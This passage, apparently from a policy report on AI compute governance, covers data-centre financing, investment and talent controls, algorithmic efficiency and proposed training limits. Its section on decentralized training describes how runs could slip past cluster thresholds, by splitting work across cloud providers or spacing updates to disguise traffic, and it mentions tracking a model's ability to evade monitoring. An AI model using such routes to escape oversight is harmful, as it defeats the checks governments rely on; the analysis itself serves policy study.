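B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders, partly because they lack Broadcom's support and partly because they get repaid last. Epoch AI therefore treats the difference as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth.

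Even at that maximum, the promise saves Anthropic a fairly modest $660 million a year (an extra 2.75 per cent interest on $24 billion). That is about 7 per cent of the $10 billion that Patel says a gigawatt of AI computing earns in rent. But the rates don't show how much people would lend without support. They lent $4.5 billion at 8.5 per cent, and might not have lent $34.5 billion at any rate Anthropic could afford.

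Epoch AI concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Its main evidence was one company that succeeded, and much of the debt dated from early 2026, when lenders were keen on AI.

### Whether that held after the share falls

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in market value, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Xinhua reported another drop on 4 December.

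Lenders became more cautious too. Reuters found that some banks were reluctant to finance new projects even with guarantees from Google or Anthropic. This challenges Epoch AI's argument, which depends on guarantees being enough to attract lenders.

Weaker companies were already paying more to borrow before November. Dong Jing's October article for Wallstreetcn, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes a $2.3 billion bond from CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner building a data centre for Meta. CleanSpark offered 7.875 per cent interest and still had to sell it at a discount. All four risky data-centre bonds since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, dropped a planned bond in October but got a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup.

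The largest companies could still borrow. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and others had raised $67 billion since late October. That brought the year's total for the big cloud companies to $296 billion, above Goldman Sachs's forecast of $250 billion. Goldman expected $440 billion in 2027. But investors wanted a higher return on AI debt than on other corporate debt. Highly rated AI bonds paid 1.48 percentage points more than government bonds, compared with 0.77 points for other highly rated corporate bonds.

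Epoch AI's conclusion therefore still seems right for the strongest companies and many of the projects they support, but not for weaker developers. TSMC had no chips to spare on 4 December, which suggests a shortage of money wasn't yet limiting total computing capacity. But chip orders respond slowly, so a shortage of money that began in November might not show up until well into 2027.

The companies offering guarantees also have limits. Alphabet, Google's parent, invested $132.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $127.1 billion its operations generated (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for an OpenAI site in Ohio, but cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*).

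### How plentiful power would affect borrowing

Plentiful electricity would make individual projects easier to finance. Asthana (2026), in *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite*, lists electricity supply among the decisive factors for lenders. In the autumn, Oracle gave lenders a new reason to worry by citing a delay in the power supply to its New Mexico site as grounds for postponing or escaping its obligations. Dong reports that the lenders would still be entitled to their payments, but a banker expected some banks to ask for stronger protection.

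However, companies that could get power for more projects would also need more money in total. By 2027, Nvidia could have enough of TSMC's capacity for 24 to 27 GW of systems a year. Building data centres for all of them would cost:

24 × $50 billion = $1.2 trillion

27 × $50 billion = $1.35 trillion

Bank of America expects credit markets to provide about $685 billion for AI in 2027. Companies would have to cover the rest from profits or share sales, and would also have to pay for data centres that use other companies' chips. If electricity stopped limiting AI, money could therefore become a limit sooner.

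### Limits on outbound investment

The United States has restricted investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies since January 2025. For AI, the current rule bans some investments based on what a system is for or how much computing was used to train it, and requires investors to report others. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) says investors made about 100 reports on AI and chips in the first 21 months.

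In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much broader ban that would cover investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* explains that the Treasury dropped its training compute thresholds because AI was changing too fast for a single benchmark. The proposal would also ban investments in Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory, one of China's worst shortages.

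The new version isn't law yet. The public can comment until 7 December, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The proposed version would apply only above $50,000 and exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

A Chinese company can also try to escape the rules by moving abroad. The Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. The proposal would cover companies that do most of their business in China, wherever they have their headquarters.

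These limits would probably have little effect on China's computing in the near term. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company was short of chips, not money. Investors from other countries could also replace some American investors, although Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules.

### Conditions on public money

A government that subsidises a project can set conditions. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 required companies that took its subsidies for chip factories to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking significantly in China for ten years. A government could similarly require a data centre with a public loan guarantee to register its chips and admit inspectors.

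But a government can attach such conditions only where developers want its money. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SB Energy says it has no agreement with any government body on funding the power plants at the Ohio site that Nvidia is supporting. Developers may be most willing to accept a government's conditions when private lenders are cautious, as they were in November.

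### Disclosure to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main contracts and risks. Bu reports that documents for a planned share sale by the London start-up Nscale revealed a $44.6 billion computing contract with Anthropic, which Anthropic can cancel without penalty if Nscale delivers late. Anthropic's own draft documents showed more than $500 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure.

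A government can use these documents to identify large projects years before they open. But they are written for investors, so they contain much more about money than about where chips are or what they are used for. Alphabet's quarterly report, for example, gives the total value of its guarantees but doesn't name the developers or tenants. Privately financed companies disclose less. A government could require all large data-centre borrowers to report their chips and main users, but that would be a new duty.

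### Checks by lenders

American export law already forbids anyone from knowingly financing a shipment that breaks the rules. Citigroup and JPMorgan recently went further, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). In a proposed loan of up to $6.6 billion to Bridge Data Centres, they added a clause that makes the borrower responsible for following American chip rules. Bridge used to sell computing to Megaspeed, which American officials are investigating over possible smuggling.

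If Bridge broke the rules, the banks could declare the loan in default. A bank might hesitate to do that while the borrower was still making payments, since it could lose money. The terms could still change. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms hadn't changed their own terms, so a borrower who disliked the clause could try one of those lenders.

Banks also sell their loans to other investors. A group led by Morgan Stanley planned to pass $15 billion of debt for a Texas site, leased to Anthropic and backed by Google, to bond investors (Colliander (2026), in *Bankernas AI-larm*). Bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold much of the riskier data-centre debt, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. A government that wanted lenders to check how borrowers used their chips would have to apply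 the requirement to all of these lenders or put the duty on the borrower.

### Could a few guarantors be a chokepoint?

Broadcom, Google and Nvidia might be easier to regulate than hundreds of lenders. All three are American, and their support lets projects such as Anthropic's borrow more cheaply. A government could let them guarantee only data centres that register their chips and accept inspections.

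Guarantors already know something about the final user. Zhang's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单* cites a report that Google had guaranteed leases at about ten projects totaling 2.4 GW. When Google's executives assess a guarantee, they consider whether the final user could fail, even if another company holds the lease. They could also ask how that user plans to use the chips.

Guarantees also last much longer than a chip sale. Google's run for up to 15 years, and Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio shrinks over 20 years. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Ohio guarantee covers the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. A government could make inspections a condition of a guarantee for its whole term, whereas a seller has little power over chips once the buyer has paid for them.

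But guarantees support only a small part of the industry. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at seven large technology companies. When Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt that figure from company filings, guarantees for other companies came to about $115 billion, or 4 per cent. Adding Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee from August raised the share to about 7 per cent. Most of the rest was the seven companies' own leases and orders.

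Some of those leases also help developers borrow, because lenders trust Microsoft or Meta to pay the rent. A rule that covered the big companies' leases as well as their guarantees would reach many more data centres. But the same companies can build their own data centres. According to Yicai's summary of the Federal Reserve report, strong cash flow had reduced how much the big cloud companies needed to borrow, at least until 2026. State-funded projects in China or the Gulf can also proceed without an American guarantor.

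If chips are scarce, refusing guarantees might not reduce total computing. If Anthropic couldn't finance its TPUs, for example, Google could sell them to someone else or use them itself, so the refusal would move computing from an AI laboratory to a richer company. A government that wanted less computing overall would do better to limit the number of chips Google could deliver.

### Credit against the five questions

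Weaker developers are short of money, and plentiful power could leave others short too by allowing them to start more projects. A few companies provide most of the known guarantees, but far more can lend, and the richest AI companies can pay for much of their building themselves. A government therefore has more influence through capital and credit over start-ups than over Microsoft or a state-backed Chinese company.

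Outsiders can track large borrowing through company filings, but the amount borrowed is only a rough measure of computing power because some chips provide much more of it per dollar than others. Private loans are also harder to track than public bonds.

Refusing new credit can immediately stop the next project of a developer that relies on borrowing, but projects with committed loans would continue. For example, lenders expect to pay out about $24 billion of Anthropic's chip debt in stages by summer 2027, as the equipment arrives. Cutting off credit wouldn't necessarily shut down finished data centres either, because Broadcom or Google could take over the leases and keep the chips running if Anthropic or Fluidstack failed.

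## Controlling talent and research

Engineers who build chips and chipmaking machines affect how soon a country can make its own AI hardware, while researchers who improve AI methods affect how much anyone can do with the hardware they already have. Governments have tried to restrict both groups but have more experience restricting the engineers.

### Engineers who build chips and machines

Since October 2022, a "US person" has needed a licence to help develop or make advanced chips at a factory in China, even if the work uses no American goods. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. The rule applies to processors at 16 nanometres or below and to advanced memory.

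ASML told its American staff within days to stop serving customers in China. American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory company YMTC. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. These Americans had to get a licence, change their work or give up their citizenship. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC had listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as American in its annual reports, but the report it published in 2025 listed him as Chinese.

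In October 2023 the United States exempted people who work for companies based in America or allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese companies. It never covered Dutch or Taiwanese engineers with no American ties, and China has recruited many of them. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, joined SMIC in 2017 and led its work on 14- and 7-nanometre chips. Reuters found that China's recruitment drive for foreign chip experts offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). People who pass Taiwan's most important technologies to foreign powers now face up to 12 years in prison. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators accused 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, of recruiting there illegally.

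Experienced people can save a company years of trial and error, but they also need tools and money. Nikkei reported in 2020 that two new Chinese chipmakers had hired more than 100 former TSMC engineers and managers. One of them, HSMC, ran out of money and closed in 2021 without producing a commercial chip. The former ASML employees in Shenzhen still lacked mirrors like Zeiss's. Controls on engineers therefore supplement controls on tools but are a poor substitute for them. They also can't undo what an engineer has already taught new colleagues.

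### How better methods weaken hardware controls

As researchers improve their methods, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates that Barnett cites. At 3 times a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take this much after five years:

10^26 ÷ 3^5 = 10^26 ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10^23

The table shows how long that would take on 16 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would leave unmonitored.

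| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | About 330 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | About 16 months |
| 10 times | 10^21 | About 29 hours |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10^17 | About 14 seconds |

The last row is absurd, so even if 60 times was right for a recent year, that rate can't continue for five. Even the 3-times row is a problem for every hardware control. A training compute threshold has to fall at the same rate to keep covering the same capability, and inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters. Export controls and bans on chipmaking tools delay a buyer less if the buyer learns to do more with each chip. If governments froze the world's stock of chips, a threefold gain in efficiency over a year would have the same effect as the tripling of the stock in 2025.

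### Why the estimates differ so widely

The estimates don't all measure the same thing. The figure of 3 times comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Barnett works there.)

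The same data can give different estimates depending on how they are summarized. MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed to reach each of several capability levels fell. The weighted average was a 60-fold drop per year, but the median was 16-fold.

The data are also thin, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimated how much capability improved at a fixed amount of compute, and its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that one of his own papers wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. One critic calculated that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of his estimate. Ho's best guess is now 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the answer lies between 2 and 50.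 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

Much of the gain may come from better training data, such as the answers of a stronger model, which a smaller model learns to imitate. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute, but the 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Developers who catch up in this way depend on someone else having done a large training run. If governments stopped such runs, these developers could still learn from existing models but would have no better ones to copy.

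Some improvements also work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. This conclusion extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 operations to models trained with 10^23.

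If that extrapolation is right, limits on chips would slow research too, because researchers would be less able to find and use improvements that help at large scale. The literature review in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this, finding that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. But a 2025 study by Barnett found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both findings can be true if small experiments produce many modest improvements and large experiments produce the few that matter most. In that case, a freeze on chips would slow the fall in compute requirements but not stop it.

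### Training across many small clusters

Some research makes large clusters less necessary. Big companies can already train a model across their own sites. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96 per cent of single-site speed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites. Each of those sites would still be visible to satellites. Training over the ordinary internet, on computers with many different owners, is much harder to detect.

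Chips in a data centre normally exchange updates after every small batch of data. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. Developers get around the problem by communicating less:

1. Each participant downloads a copy of the model and a different share of the data.
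2. It trains its copy alone for dozens or even hundreds of steps.
3. It works out how its copy has changed and sends only the largest changes, roughly rounded. It saves the rest for later rounds.
4. Every participant averages the changes it receives, updates its copy and starts again.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 30 steps per round and compressed the updates more than 146-fold, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s to hold the model. A second method splits the model, so that each participant holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. This lets people with a single consumer graphics card take part, as they did in the run that *Agora* (2026) describes. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) applied the same idea to a larger model.

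| Run | Hardware | Model and data | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | At least eight B200s per participant | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (*Agora*) | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards, for 40 days | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 48 older A100s in five American data centres | 100 billion parameters, 1.1 billion tokens | 7 × 10^20 |

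Orion-100B has the most parameters but ran for only about two days, to test the system. Covenant-72B used the most compute, about a two-hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP training run, and performed about as well as a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023.

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Adding participants also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates by extrapolation that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single site for the same result. Still, a network that matched the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins,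 could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

Rules based on cluster size would catch some of these runs and miss others. Eight B200s equal roughly 18 to 20 H100s, so Covenant's participants would be just over the limit of 16. Pluralis-8B's consumer cards would be far below it, yet the run exceeded the 10^22 operations above which Scher and colleagues want training monitored. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies, so each saw only a small job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests the companies could spot this by comparing data traffic, but they would have to share information. Participants in one earlier run exchanged updates only every 38 minutes and could have waited longer to disguise the pattern.

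Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Mueller, who is more sceptical. He calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governments could control it only by controlling all such computing. That overstates the difficulty for frontier training, because training runs over the internet are still far behind the frontier. His objection is stronger against controls on a fixed level of capability. If training efficiency keeps improving 3 times a year, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match today's 10^26 FLOP runs in about five years. Cheap electricity would also help internet training, because people could afford to keep older, less efficient chips running.

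### How many researchers matter, and where they work

If hardware controls can't keep up with research, governments might try to slow the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors listed for six models, 2,708 in all, and roughly doubled the total to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. A much smaller group may be essential. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure.

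Many AI researchers have moved between China and the United States. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China. Only 28 per cent worked there, while 42 per cent worked in the United States. Most who settle in America seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

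China can now train its own experts, though. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never studied or worked abroad, so American visa rules couldn't have stopped them from joining the company.

Both governments have made it harder for researchers to move. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students with links to military research, and in September 2025 it announced a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. In the same year, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Both sets of restrictions tend to keep researchers in China. If Washington wants to slow Chinese AI, it would probably do better to let more Chinese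 researchers come and stay.

### Proposals to restrict research, and their costs

Scher and colleagues would go much further as part of an international halt. They would restrict research on better general-purpose training methods, distributed training, chip manufacturing and chip design. Officials would monitor some of this research and ban the rest, but work on uses such as drug discovery would remain legal. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some companies.

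Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. He thinks intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers would be the most effective against secret projects, and points to the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Declared laboratories could run software that reviews their code and reports only possible violations to inspectors. Scher estimates that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. The remaining researchers could still do a lot with clusters too small to find.

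These measures would limit what people can study, publish and teach, and where they can work. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. It would also be hard to decide which research to restrict, since nobody can reliably predict which idea will make general-purpose AI more capable. A cautious university might avoid whole subjects to protect its staff from prosecution.

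Supporters reply that the danger justifies exceptional rules and that most people would never encounter them. They also cite precedents. American law treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of them. But the courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The government also controlled encryption, but relaxed those controls in 1996. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium reinforced nuclear secrecy, whereas someone with a new training method may need only a few chips to test it.

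Some options restrict researchers less. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. In 1975 biologists agreed among themselves not to carry out certain dangerous genetic experiments. Governments could copy the first approach by funding AI researchers to work on safety or medicine. They could also protect whistleblowers without monitoring every researcher, though neither measure would stop a determined state.

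### When AI does the research

Limits on researchers also become weaker as AI takes over their work. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives one measure of the effect at OpenAI. Contributors to its Codex programming tool completed very-high-effort code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. This covers only one project, and writing code is only part of research. People still chose many of the experiments and judged the results. But if AI lets each researcher do several times as much, a government that removes half of them may still leave progress faster than it was before.

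In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it or a rival succeeds, interviews, travel bans and employment checks will have much less effect, because a company could replace a missing researcher with another copy of a model. Scher thinks regulators would have one advantage, because monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

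Automated researchers need chips for their own computation and for their experiments, so hardware controls would become the main way to limit research. Millions of automated researchers might still not produce millions of times the progress. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining their work could hold them back. But if someone stole or published a model that could do AI research, people could run it on clusters far too small for satellites to find.

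## Choosing levers under different resource assumptions

Officials have to settle their aim before they ask which input is scarce. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival such as China needs its own companies to have more computing than the rival's, and refusing to sell China chips helps with that. Slowing AI worldwide requires both sides to have less computing, so the refusal doesn't help if a data centre in Texas takes the chips instead. Some governments may only want to know who is training what, which would be useful for either purpose.

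### Keeping a lead over a rival

CNAS wants scarce chips to go to American and allied companies rather than to China. It argues that selling a chip to even a harmless Chinese buyer does damage, because it frees another chip for someone dangerous. Its plan also relies on having enough chips to export to friendly countries, so that they build on American technology.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues care more about where the chips run. They propose an informal network of democracies that would approve one another's data-centre investments quickly, share safety research and agree on how to report incidents. A country that hosts data centres can tax and inspect them and set conditions on their use. They aim to shift AI's growth towards democracies rather than speed it up overall.

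The case for building abroad rests largely on electricity. China generates about 9,500 terawatt-hours a year and the United States about 4,300, but the United States, India and America's main allies together generate well over China's total. The Gulf states together generate only about 800, and data centres there can be attacked, as when Iran struck two Amazon sites in the UAE in March 2026.

### An agreement to stop large training runs

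Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can do it safely. That could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement they propose, and people could keep using existing models.

| What the agreement covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
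| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of existing models above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100s | Owners must move them to declared, monitored sites within 120 days |
| National registers of these clusters | Governments update them at least every 90 days |
| Moving chips | Needs 14 days' notice and approval |

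Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would reach 10^22 operations in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small cluster could therefore run modest experiments without supervision, but would find it impractical to train a banned model.

The ban would start well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list thresholds for three other proposals. One would ban training above 10^25 operations, and the other two only above 10^27. Those higher limits now look too loose. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 operations, often far less. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

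Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a country that broke the rules would normally face sanctions and visa bans first. If those failed, other members could sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its AI hardware by military force. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States and China both seem very unlikely to do that, or to bomb the other for refusing. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

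In their Carnegie paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies with a clear lead would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. Scher and colleagues disagree about where the danger comes from. They think that superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone, whoever built it, so a lead would only determine who made the mistake. They estimate that if the US paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

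### Keeping the option to slow down

A government that isn't ready to choose can still avoid losing the option. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how reversible each one is. Governments could reverse a refusal to admit inspectors, for example, if they became worried enough. Finding chips that have spread to thousands of small owners would be difficult. A better training method or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

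Barnett's recommendations would cost much less than a halt. Governments would track chips, keep chipmaking in few places, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from cloud companies instead of owning hardware. AI companies would report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and chip stockpiles, perhaps to inspectors permanently on site. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same equipment and institutions as stopping it. A government that only wanted to keep a lead in AI could also use many of these measures, since it would still need to know where chips go.

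### Limiting capability instead of hardware

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits for the whole industry, measured by perplexity (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity expresses *pretraining loss*, which shows how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so lower is better. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

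Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea but objected to relying on loss alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he explains that loss doesn't measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

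Kaplan thinks companies could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Kaplan also thinks a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

A regulator could use both training compute and loss. A compute threshold can count the operations used in reinforcement learning, which loss misses, but it doesn't reflect better methods. Loss does reflect better methods of pre-training. Capability limits don't depend on which input is scarce, so they would apply equally in all five cases below. But they bind only companies that accept them and report honestly, so a government would still need hardware controls for everyone else.

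### How much existing computing could change hands

If governments froze the world's stock of chips, frontier developers could still grow by taking over chips that other people use. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta about 15 per cent. Much of the rest probably went to recommender systems, smaller developers' language models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

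If the five together had 35 to 45 per cent of the total, taking over the rest would multiply their computing by 2.2 to 2.9. OpenAI's computing was growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace the five would absorb the rest in seven to nine months. They couldn't get all of it, because some is in China and Meta would not switch off its advertising system. Even so, the first few months of a freeze might do little to slow frontier training.

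Computing power can change hands quickly because nobody has to move the chips. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A register that listed only owners would not have shown this change. At 30 per cent of peak speed, Colossus 1 alone could perform 10^24 operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in about an hour and a half, and 10^26 in under a week.

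This reserve also weakens an argument for hosting data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country with even a single-digit share of the world's computing could gain influence like an oil exporter's by threatening to take it offline. But a rich AI laboratory that lost access to that computing could probably replace it by outbidding companies that run recommender systems, so the loss would fall mostly on poorer users. The reserve may soon shrink, however. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's computing and quadruple it each year while the total triples. Within five years they would use about 80 per cent, leaving little for them to take over from other users.

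### If power is plentiful everywhere

If electricity no longer limited AI, chips would be the limit in every country, so export licences and production caps on chips would become more effective. Controls on grid connections and building permits would lose most of their effect, because a developer could build elsewhere.

CNAS's plan fits this case well. The Carnegie coalition would lose much of its commercial appeal, which depends on some countries supplying power sooner than others. If every country could connect a data centre quickly, hosts would have to compete on things that matter less to developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $550 million, while typical state tax incentives are worth $338 million and moderate tariffs on servers cost $172 million.

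An international halt would still be possible, but governments would lose the extra time that power shortages have given them.

### If power is plentiful only where chips are restricted

This is close to the situation in late 2026. China has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make, while many American sites are waiting for electricity.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of chips but can power only 66, and China has 5 units and unlimited power. Selling China 10 of the idle units would not reduce American computing, but it would triple China's from 5 to 15. CNAS would be right to worry about helping a rival, though wrong to count those 10 units as chips lost to American companies. Sending all 34 idle units to allies with spare power would raise the alliance's computing from 66 to 100, which makes the Carnegie plan the best fit.

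Limits on the number of chips would work well against China, and better than limits on chip performance. In the United States, officials who grant grid connections would have a lot of influence. If launch became cheap enough, companies might also put data centres in orbit to escape the power shortage, which would make launch permits a more useful control.

Inspectors enforcing a halt would have to look for idle chips as well as running ones. A warehouse full of stored processors gives off no heat for a satellite to detect, and the owner could install them as soon as power became available.

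### If power is plentiful only in the countries that control chips

When electricity is scarce, the restricted country can't run more chips of the kind it already has. It can get more computing only from chips that do more work per watt, so limits on chip performance become very effective. American export rules use total processing performance, which ignores electricity use. A rule for this case should also measure computing per watt.

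Limiting the number of ordinary chips would do little to constrain a buyer who already had some in storage. But in the countries that control chips, every export would reduce domestic computing, so CNAS's plan would be appropriate again. American companies would have less reason to build in allied countries, though the United States would still depend on ASML and TSMC.

China is unlikely to be short of power, so the case where one country is short of power and its rivals are not is more relevant to smaller countries with weak grids. This imbalance would also make a halt harder to negotiate, because the country short of power would see its rivals expanding freely and would want inspectors in their data centres before agreeing to stop.

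### If chips need much less power

If chips became more efficient, chip production would still be the limit, but data centres would be harder to find. With chips that did ten times as much computing per watt as Abilene's, a 10-megawatt site could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. A 1-megawatt site, whose chillers would look like a hospital's, could do it in about five months.

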